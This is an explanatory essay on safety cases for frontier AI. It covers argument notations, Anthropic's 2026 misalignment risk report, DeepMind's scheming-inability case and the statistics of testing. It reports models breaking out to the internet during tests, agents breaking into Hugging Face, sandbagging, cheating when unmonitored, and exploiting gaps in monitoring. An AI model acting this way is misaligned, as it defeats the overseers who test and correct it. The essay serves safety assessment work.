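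Each of these claims needs breaking down further. The sandbox will have no network path to the weights for six months only if the design includes no such path, the running configuration matches the design, and nobody changes the configuration. The second condition is easy to take for granted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

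### Two notations

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, developed the claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) notation in the 1990s. A CAE diagram has a shape for each, and the argument shape between a claim and its subclaims contains the reason the subclaims are enough. Most steps follow one of a few patterns. Larkfield uses decomposition when it splits the risk by route, and calculation when it adds up the three limits. Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one, as when "Mason is safe" becomes a probability over six months. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another that is equivalent in the relevant respect. If Larkfield tests one copy of Mason and runs another, it needs a substitution step, and the two copies should have the same tools and permissions.

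Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly and others developed at the University of York in the same decade, is more common in high-risk industries. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three quarters of British military aircraft with safety cases used it. Engineers draw claims as rectangles called goals, reasoning as parallelograms called strategies, and evidence as circles called solutions. A solution contains only a reference to data or results, not a claim. GSN also has symbols for context and assumptions, so Larkfield can attach "400 named engineers, at most 10,000 tasks a day" to the top goal, where it is easy to see. A small diamond marks a goal that still lacks support.

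The choice between them matters less than whether the author writes the reasoning down. Feakins and colleagues examined a published template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. They found that the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rested directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The hard part of the case is that missing argument, which would have had to explain why a model that fails a particular set of tests poses no such risk.

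### Defeaters and reusable theories

A tidy diagram can record the reasons to believe a claim and leave out the reasons to doubt it. In 2020, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who have worked on safety cases for decades, proposed a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. It requires the author to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the case, and to record each one beside the part it calls into question.

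A defeater can target a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. Suppose reviewers at Larkfield caught 57 of 60 malicious changes that a test team had planted in Mason's code. If an engineer finds one of the planted changes running on a live server, that is a reason to doubt the claim that review stops such changes. If the reviewers knew the test was taking place that week, the evidence is unreliable. And if people wrote the planted changes, the inference is doubtful, because Mason might hide a change in ways that nobody on the test team would think of. The author must refute each defeater with further argument and evidence, change the system or the claim, or accept the remaining doubt and explain why it is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case finished when its authors and reviewers can find no further doubt that would change the decision.

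They also want each step to be deductive as far as possible, so that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. This forces authors to state what they would otherwise leave out. Larkfield's claims about the sandbox and the approved code show that the weights stay in the building only when combined with the claim about all other routes, and an author using a looser method might never have written that row.

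Assurance 2.0 separates what somebody measured from what the safety case needs to claim. For example, the measurement might be that reviewers caught 57 of 60 planted changes, while the case needs the claim that they will catch at least 90% of the malicious changes Mason writes. Connecting the two requires a theory that explains why this type of evidence supports this type of claim. Specialists can review a theory once, and many safety cases can then use it. A bridge engineer, for example, does not have to re-establish how steel fatigues. AI developers have few such theories. In particular, nobody has a settled account of how far good behaviour in a test carries over to real use when the model may recognise the test.

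A team can follow Assurance 2.0 without being honest with itself. Under pressure, it will tend to list doubts it knows how to answer, so someone without a stake in the launch should write some of the defeaters.

### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues published a framework that sorts arguments for AI safety by what would prevent harm. In an inability argument, the model could not cause harm even if it tried. In a safeguards argument, which they call a control argument, measures around the model would stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the model could cause harm but would not. They add a fourth type for the future, in which people defer to an AI adviser they have good reason to trust.

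Inability arguments are the easiest to support because they require no claims about a model's goals. But they weaken as models improve, and this can happen quickly. Suppose stealing the weights takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. An argument that a model is too unreliable for long tasks may therefore stop holding within a model generation or two.

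Anthropic's reports from 2026 rely on a narrower inability. One of the main claims in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model could not undermine the company's alignment assessment, its study of whether the model behaves as intended. This claim rested partly on the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. Anthropic had seen the stronger Claude Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and had seen earlier versions actively obfuscate in rare cases, but it still judged that the model's deception abilities did not invalidate its evidence. An inability to hide intentions is not an inability to cause harm, and a model may be able to do a great deal of damage long before it can deceive its assessors.

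Trustworthiness and safeguards arguments both depend on that narrower claim. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a model that can fake it, and a monitor is of little use against a model that can evade it. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic encountered this problem in its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which took six months and information from hundreds of people. Bowman says that without monitoring, current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things". Anthropic found it inadequate to treat capability, alignment and control as three separate pillars. A realistic case has to combine partial arguments and show that they do not all fail for the same reason.

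### How Anthropic argues that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the fullest published example of such a combination. Its section on misalignment mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The section covers the danger that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could use that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, raising the risk of serious harm later.

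Anthropic defines misalignment for a single computation in a given context. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave). This definition excludes honest mistakes. It also means that a model can be misaligned while its output looks harmless.

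The total risk is the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that nobody prevents. Anthropic divides it into three parts:

R = R(covered) + R(uncovered) + R(engineered)

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally in training and causes harm through one of eight listed pathways. Uncovered risk comes from misalignment that also arises naturally but causes harm through a pathway not on the list. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or another AI deliberately introduced.

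In two of the eight pathways, a model could undermine safety research, either by holding back effort on all of it or by sabotaging particular projects. In another two, a model could help a future misaligned model by leaving backdoors in code or by poisoning that model's training data. A model could also escape control by copying itself to outside computers or by running unnoticed on Anthropic's own. In the last two, a model could undermine research at other large AI developers or decisions in major governments.

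Anthropic then splits covered risk by type of misalignment. Known misalignment is the sort it has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it needs conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. For each type,

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents.

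Zvi Mowshowitz calls these formulas accounting identities in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his claim-by-claim commentary on the document. The formulas are true whatever the facts are, so the argument depends on the eight claims about how large their terms are.

| Claim | What Anthropic concludes | Where it enters the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Supports the claims below |
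| 2 | Known misalignment has low expected harm | Harm, known |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Probability, pervasive |
| 4 | Unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment has low expected harm | Probability and harm, context-dependent |
| 5 | Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Unprevented share, known and context-dependent |
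| 6 | It is somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from pervasive misalignment | Unprevented share, pervasive |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Uncovered risk |
| 8 | The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Engineered risk |

Anthropic gives four reasons for Claim 3. Earlier models trained in similar ways did not turn out to be pervasively misaligned. When researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the results were not subtle. The current models' training seems unlikely to have produced pervasive misalignment without any sign of it, and the alignment assessment found none. Anthropic says the evidence from earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely", while the evidence from deliberate training makes it only "somewhat unlikely".

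Part of Claim 5 is an argument about harms that Anthropic could still reverse. The argument is that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them where Anthropic monitors, so the monitoring would catch at least one and staff would then reverse the harm. If a model made ten attempts, each with an independent 20% chance of discovery, Anthropic would have an 89% chance of catching at least one. But one model's attempts are not independent, because a model that can tell where nobody is watching may make all ten there. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring.

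### Why so much depends on Claim 1

Most of these claims rest partly on things that Anthropic has looked for and not seen. Not seeing them is evidence of their absence only if they would have been visible, which Claim 1 is meant to establish. Claim 1 concerns covert capabilities, which Anthropic defines as a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate and limit its behaviour. Anthropic relies on tests in which models did poorly at complex reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave. The company acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

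Bayes' rule shows how much a model's covert capabilities can weaken the evidence from a clean result. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic. Suppose that, before any checks, there is a 10% chance that a model is severely and pervasively misaligned, and that a model without such misalignment always passes. If the model lacks covert capabilities and the checks catch misalignment 95% of the time, a clean result reduces the chance to 0.005 / 0.905, or about 0.55%. If the model has strong covert capabilities and the checks catch misalignment only 10% of the time, the developer sees the same clean result, but the chance is still about 9%.

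Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but he expects it to become less likely. He points out that the evidence for it comes from evaluations, and that a model with strong covert capabilities could recognise an evaluation and underperform on purpose. Anthropic also lists this as a limitation. The claim is still worth making because it is narrower than "the model is aligned" and researchers can test parts of it directly. For example, they can instruct a model to hide a task from a monitor and measure how often it succeeds.

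### Testing the structure with numbers

Safety engineers call a weakness that defeats several protections at once, like the damp in the lift shaft, a common cause. Suppose, again for illustration, that Mason tries to send weights out of Larkfield, and that the sandbox, the monitor and the engineers' review each fail to stop it one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Now add a one-in-twenty chance of a shared weakness that defeats all three:

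0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095

The result is about one in twenty, some 51 times the original figure. A fourth independent barrier of the same quality would lower it only to 0.0501, while halving the chance of the shared weakness would lower it to about 0.026. Larkfield should therefore look for what the barriers have in common before adding another. If the weakness were less severe, raising each barrier's failure rate to one in two instead of disabling it, the combined figure would be about 0.007.

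Shared weaknesses of this kind are sometimes mundane. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes one that Anthropic disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rated Claude's answers used it without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges this way. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so traffic that should have gone to reviewers never reached them. The block and the review log would look like two barriers on a diagram, but one setting controlled both. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

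A failure of Claim 1 in Anthropic's argument would have the same effect, because it would raise several terms at once. The next table gives illustrative values for covered risk. The harm figure is the chance that the misalignment would cause a catastrophe if nobody prevented it, and the probabilities for pervasive misalignment come from the Bayes' rule calculation above.

| Misalignment | If Claim 1 is true | If Claim 1 is false |
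|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 1 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.0055 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.00055 | 0.09 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0162 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005 | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0009 |
| Total | 0.0007 | 0.018 |

With these values, a developer certain of Claim 1 would put the risk at about 1 in 1,400. A developer who is 95% sure of it must add 5% of 0.018 to 95% of 0.0007, which gives about 0.0016, or 1 in 640. The 5% doubt accounts for more than half of that risk, so a stronger test of covert capabilities could change the total a good deal, while better monitoring of ordinary misbehaviour would hardly change it.

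### The rating

Anthropic states its conclusions in words rather than multiplying numbers in this way. In August it raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave several models a cybersecurity task and internet access, with some of the usual safeguards removed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 10 of 122 runs led to unsanctioned actions against real targets, and 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published the report, and it wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

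Raising the rating was prudent, and a company that followed its formal argument regardless of events would be more worrying. But something other than the written argument determined the rating. Under Assurance 2.0, Anthropic would have recorded the incident as a defeater and attached it to the claims it threatens, most obviously the claim that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic would then have had to change the argument itself.

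Mowshowitz also finds the labels inconsistent. Anthropic rates engineered risk as "low" under Claim 8, so the total risk, which includes it, could not be "very low". He is inclined to call the total "medium". Nobody has strictly defined the labels, so this disagreement is as hard to settle as one over OpenAI's "acceptable levels" of risk. A probability would look more certain than it was, but it would let readers see how far apart he and Anthropic are. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an independent evaluator, also published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

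### The list of pathways

Mowshowitz's main objection is to Claim 7. He calls a list of pathways "useful, and necessary", but thinks Anthropic uses it to rule out everything not on the list, which it can't do. He says Anthropic tends to describe the clearest form of a danger, argue that this form is unlikely, and conclude that the danger itself is unlikely. That inference fails if the danger takes a less clear form.

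He compares the problem to testing a model on the questions it was trained on. Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then worked out how to deal with each one, so its success on those eight is little evidence that it could deal with a ninth. The comparison would favour Anthropic only if someone else had drawn up the list after the safeguards were in place.

The objection gains some support from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Mowshowitz thinks most of what happened was incidental harm, including corruption of OpenAI's own training pipeline. Nearly all of Anthropic's pathways describe a model that deliberately does damage. An agent that corrupts safety research while pursuing a high score fits them poorly, though the consequences may be just as bad.

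In Anthropic's defence, any analysis has to start from some list of pathways, and its formula at least includes a term for unlisted ones, which many safety cases would leave out. Anthropic also defines harm-inducing misalignment to include harm that the model does not intend, so it could add incidental damage to the list without changing the formula. But it has no estimate of how much the list leaves out.

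A developer could roughly estimate how many pathways its list is missing with a method that biologists use to count fish and software engineers have used to estimate how many bugs an inspection missed. Two teams list pathways without consulting each other. If one team finds 8, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 10 / 6, or about 13. The teams have found 12 distinct pathways, so perhaps one is missing. If only 3 appeared on both lists, the estimate would be about 27, with about 12 still to find. The method probably underestimates the total, because both teams will miss pathways that are hard for anyone to think of. Even so, a small overlap would be strong evidence that the list is not ready to support Claim 7.

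Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble as it happens. The four break-ins during cybersecurity tests support him. Anthropic found three of them in July 2026, when it searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. That search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan, and found nothing else as severe. These incidents weaken Claim 5 more than Claim 1. Claim 5 requires people to find a problem while they can still correct it, and the incidents show that months can pass before anyone looks. They do not show that a model hid anything from its overseers, which would bear on Claim 1, because the evidence was in stored transcripts where a later search could find it.

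### The objection from established practice

Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases in AI come too late, but they also have a broader complaint. Researchers such as Clymer and Buhl recommend the method because it has worked in other industries. If they leave out most of what those industries do, that success no longer supports the recommendation, and what they call a "safety case" is only a collection of test results.

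One omission is systematic hazard analysis. Safety engineers begin by listing everything about a system that could cause harm, keep the list in a log, and assign someone to deal with each item. AI researchers tend to start from catastrophic outcomes. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned a slightly wrong goal, which could be considered a hazard whenever it occurs or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. A team that waits for the larger harm may never record smaller failures it could have learned from. Anthropic's definition of misalignment is broad enough to include these failures, but its risk calculation includes only the catastrophic pathways.

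Feakins and colleagues also object to writing separate safety cases for different stages, such as the first phase of training and release, because a decision at one stage affects the hazards at the next. In their GSN example, the top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They place two hazardous events beneath it: deceptive alignment and a model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction. For each event, they divide the controls into those applied during development, at deployment and afterwards. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. British regulators expect that owner to reduce a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a principle known as "as low as reasonably practicable".

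This principle is harder to apply to AI than the proposal suggests. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, and they offer the principle as a way to ease the problem. But weighing a precaution's cost against its gain requires the gain to be finite. If the harm has no limit, no precaution is ever grossly disproportionate, and the principle would forbid every deployment. A developer who wants to use it must first put a finite value on the worst outcome, which few are willing to do in public.

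AI researchers can also reply that they cannot trace a model's behaviour to its design, so tests of the finished model have to support more of the argument. The GSN example also relies on such tests. As evidence that developers can reduce risk, Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. OpenAI and Apollo also found that models behaved better when they recognised a test, so part of that drop may not carry over to real use. A well-drawn diagram makes a doubtful inference like this easier to find but does not remove it.

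Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. On this point the newcomers' proposal seems to offer more than established practice. Feakins and colleagues reply that the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. That rejection is a reason for caution, but someone still needs to argue the other side when the developer writes the case, pays for the tests and wants to release the model. Defeaters, which are stated reasons why the argument might be wrong, meet much of that need within the safety case itself.

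Anthropic's report does some of what Feakins and colleagues want. It covers how the company trained the models as well as how they behave, and describes a search for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic also reviewed the risks before it used Model 2 internally, but as Mowshowitz notes, that review was short and relied mostly or entirely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Larkfield could do better with Mason's successor by opening a hazard log before training starts. It is too late to do this for version 4.2, so Larkfield will have to rely on testing the model it has.

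## Showing what a model cannot do

Larkfield's tests would be most reassuring if they showed that the model behind Mason could not copy the weights out even if it tried. To argue this, a developer identifies the abilities the harm requires, builds test tasks that stand in for them, gets the model's best performance on those tasks, and leaves a margin for improvement before the next round of tests. Most mistakes in this work make a model look weaker than it is, which can lead the developer to judge a dangerous model safe.

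### From a harm to a test score

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company does this for cyberattacks. Google staff studied at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases. They asked experts what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of it AI might automate. They settled on four skills that such attacks require: researching a target, building attack tools, using existing tools and staying hidden.

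Google and an outside partner then wrote 50 challenges to test these skills, 12 of them hard. Each challenge isolates one difficult task, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. Such tests measure the real ability only indirectly, and a model can fail one for irrelevant reasons or pass it by a trick. Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the hard challenges. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both without the shortcuts, and cautiously counted them as solved.

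Capability elicitation means drawing out the model's best performance. For the cyber challenges, Google gave the model a command line, a web search tool and prompts to plan its work. It allowed 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and required only one success. For tests of AI research, it gave the model 16 attempts of two hours each and in most cases took the best result. A developer can go further by training the model on similar tasks or removing its tendency to refuse. How far it should go depends on whom it is worried about. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than Google puts into assessing it, and says tests must therefore be conservative.

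The margin depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a harm would require tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and a model can manage two-hour tasks, which leaves it three doublings short. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months, the gap closes in a year. If better prompts and tools add one doubling, it closes in eight months, and a developer that tests every six months will test only once more before then.

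Google builds its margin with alert thresholds, which it sets low enough to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Google had prepared 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them, so Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level. Replacing a nearly solved test is reasonable, but a score of 0 out of 13 is less reassuring than it looks, because success at tasks with many stages can rise quickly, as in the example of the 20-step theft.

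Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for biology and chemistry. Gemini 3 Pro did not, but Google had changed the threshold under a revised framework that it considers better calibrated to real harm. The revision may well be an improvement, but a reviewer should still ask whether a model stayed inside the margin only because the developer moved it.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

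In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that the model, when used inside the company, was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend.

They considered three routes to such harm: sabotaging code, research and decisions. They argued that a model would need two abilities for any of these. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight. They thought that basic situational awareness would be enough, but that the stealth would have to match that of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled people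 from sabotaging or taking over a company.

If severe harm (H) requires both stealth (S) and situational awareness (A), then showing that a model lacks either one is enough:

H requires S and A. The model lacks S or lacks A. Therefore the model cannot cause H.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion still holds if the developer is wrong about one ability, as long as the model lacks the other.

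The paper introduced eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In a stealth test called Strategic Rule Breaking, the model works as a customer support agent and must resolve as many tickets as possible. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To score well, the model has to work out when it can cheat without being caught. In a situational awareness test called Max Tokens, a configuration file limits the model to very short outputs, but the task requires a long one. The model can succeed only if it notices the limit and edits the file.

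In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges, with 50 attempts at each. One passage of the report counts five stealth challenges, but the result covers four. Google described the results as broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro still lacked the necessary abilities. It had tested a similar earlier version, so the conclusion also depends on its judgement that the final version was not materially more capable.

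On one stealth test, Oversight Pattern, Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than its predecessors. Google counted lower scores like this as evidence that the model had not reached the threshold. But it is odd for a stronger model to do much worse than a weaker one. The prompts may not have suited the new model, or it may not have been trying, and the score alone can't rule out either.

Google also used the inability argument to discount a warning from outside testers, who found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. They may have been right, but they were relying on a handful of test scores to outweigh direct evidence of deceptive behaviour.

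These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google reported gains for the model on its AI research and misalignment tests without giving details, and judged it too inconsistent to qualify. Inconsistency is a weak form of inability, because a company that runs a model thousands of times a day should expect it to get around oversight if it can do so one time in ten. By July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, it had become hard to argue that the strongest models lack basic situational awareness. To do this, the agents had to exploit details of their setting that nobody meant them to use.

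In April 2026, Google reclassified the two abilities in its framework as a "tracked capability level", a category for significant risks that may appear below the critical levels. When a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, considering how the model tends to behave and how good the company's defences are. But the framework requires a safety case only at the critical levels. A model could therefore become so stealthy and aware that, without extra safeguards, Google could not rule out its undermining human control, and Google would still not have to make a safety case for it. This seems the wrong place to drop the requirement, because it is harder for a developer to show that a model is safe once it can no longer rely on the model's inability.

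### What the outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines the Gemini 2.5 Pro case using Assurance 2.0, the method in which reviewers record every specific reason for doubt. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind and worked mainly from published documents. They praised the case's unusually explicit structure and the open release of its tests, but found many problems.

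Several of the issues the reviewers raised concern scope. The safety case claims that the model cannot cause severe harm but never defines severe harm. In another paper, DeepMind had described it as incidents that significantly harm humanity and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers could not assess the claim without a threshold, so they set their own at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

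Barrett and colleagues also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by some DeepMind researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome, Search and Gmail. The case also lacked a system model, which is a description of what is being assured. The claim might cover the language model alone or the model with tools, long-term memory and supporting software. The case was meant to hold for the near future, but DeepMind did not say what would end that period. Barrett and colleagues point out that the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, many of which developers are actively trying to build. For example, the Max Tokens test measures whether an agent notices a bad setting and fixes it, which would please a customer.

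These objections narrow the case without refuting it. DeepMind could answer most of them by rewriting the claim to cover, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stated set of tools, used by a named group of researchers for six months. It is unclear whether DeepMind relied on the case to deploy the model or published it as research. The reviewers held it to the standard for a deployment decision. That is demanding if the case was only research, but they had some grounds for it, since the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the paper. Some of their other objections concern departures from the claims, arguments, evidence notation. Those matter less, and one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0.

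The reviewers' objection to the stealth requirement is more serious. DeepMind assumed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers offer two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, the harm came from access to a powerful system and a failure of ordinary checks, without anyone hiding anything.

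Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike failure counts as a counter-example, but one sound counter-example is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. Although both failures were accidents and DeepMind's case concerns deliberate scheming, a scheming model could make a change that looks like an honest mistake. It would still need some skill to find a gap in the checks, since most faulty updates do not crash millions of computers. The example therefore shows that severe harm can require much less stealth than DeepMind assumed, though it may still require some. How much less depends on what the model can access. Someone who can push an update to Chrome, for example, is in much the same position as someone at CrowdStrike, which makes the vagueness about internal deployment more serious.

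The comparison with employees is weak in other ways too. Models work faster than people and can produce more than anyone can review, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake. People who check a model's work get tired and come to trust a tool that is usually right. The reviewers also noticed that an argument relying on human oversight is partly a safeguards argument, so DeepMind needed to show that the oversight works.

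Once stealth is no longer clearly necessary, the case loses its fallback, and DeepMind has to show that the model lacks situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues asked how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show these particular behaviours on these particular tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks basic situational awareness in actual use. They found the same for stealth. The situational awareness tests were narrow, the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggests, and DeepMind had not ruled out that the model underperformed on purpose. The sources DeepMind cited also did not establish that "basic" awareness was the right minimum. Gemini 3 Pro's gains over its predecessors were also on situational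 awareness tests, where a repaired case would have the least margin.

Together, the CrowdStrike example and the weak evidence on awareness mean that the safety case does not justify giving the model broad access inside Google, though they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The case still supports the narrower claim that the model did not reliably scheme well on these tests. That claim would be useful as one part of a larger argument that included limits on access and some monitoring. The reviewers also object that tests of a black-box model cannot on their own give the assurance that a high-stakes decision needs, whoever the developer is. The arithmetic of testing largely supports this objection.

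### How much a clean test result can show

Suppose a model has an unknown probability p of misbehaving on any given task, and it completes n independent test tasks without misbehaving. The chance of that clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer that wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. One failure in 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. For 99% confidence after a clean run, the 3 becomes 4.6. The 95% means that if the rate were 0.1% or higher, a result this clean would happen at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%.

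In an inability test, the developer hopes the model will fail every time, so a clean run is one with no successes. A model that fails all 50 attempts at a stealth challenge could still have a success rate as high as about 6%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 50 attempts in 61% of such tests. Given 1,000 similar opportunities in real use, it would succeed about ten times.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed how quickly this becomes hopeless for rare failures. They had in mind systems such as the flight controls of airliners, for which the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of flawless testing, or about 340,000 years. A Bayesian analysis is hardly kinder. If an engineer starts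 with no particular opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of running another 1,000 without failure is only one half. An engineer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion, unless there is some other strong reason for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini examined the other reasons engineers offer, including good development practice, falling failure rates during testing and analysis of the system's structure. They concluded that combining these raises the reliability engineers can demonstrate, but not nearly enough.

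An inability argument looks like a way around this result. If a model simply can't do something, nobody needs to count how often it does it. But the developer's doubt about the inability then sets the limit on what it can claim:

risk = probability that the model has the ability after all × probability of harm if it does

If a developer is 99% sure that a model lacks an ability, and the ability would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the period, the risk is 1 in 1,000. To reach 1 in 10 million, the figure in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, the developer would have to be 99.9999% sure. Fifteen or sixteen tests, or even several hundred, cannot provide that much certainty. Limits on what the model can access reduce the 10% chance instead, and they are usually much easier to demonstrate.

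### When the model recognises the test

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. AI testing often violates both assumptions. Developers tend to run a small number of scenarios many times because good scenarios take a long time to write. If a model does nearly the same thing every time in a given scenario, the developer learns little more from 100 runs than from one.

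The assumption about resemblance can fail even when the testers make no mistake, because a model may be able to tell that it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness. The model might notice, perhaps, a company name that sounds invented, an unusually tidy set of files or a temptation placed too conveniently. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which spoils tests of its conduct, or perform worse than it can (sandbagging), which spoils tests of its abilities. The table shows the effect on 3,000 clean trials of a model's conduct. The last two rows assume that the model always behaves well when it recognises a test.

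| What is true of the 3,000 trials | Equivalent independent, informative trials | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are independent and the model recognises none | 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 30 scenarios, 100 runs each, with a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same scenario | About 275 | Above 1.1% |
| 30 scenarios, 100 runs each, with the same result every time | 30 | Above about 10% |
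| All are independent, but the model recognises 90% of them | 300 | Above 1% |
| The model recognises all of them | 0 | None |

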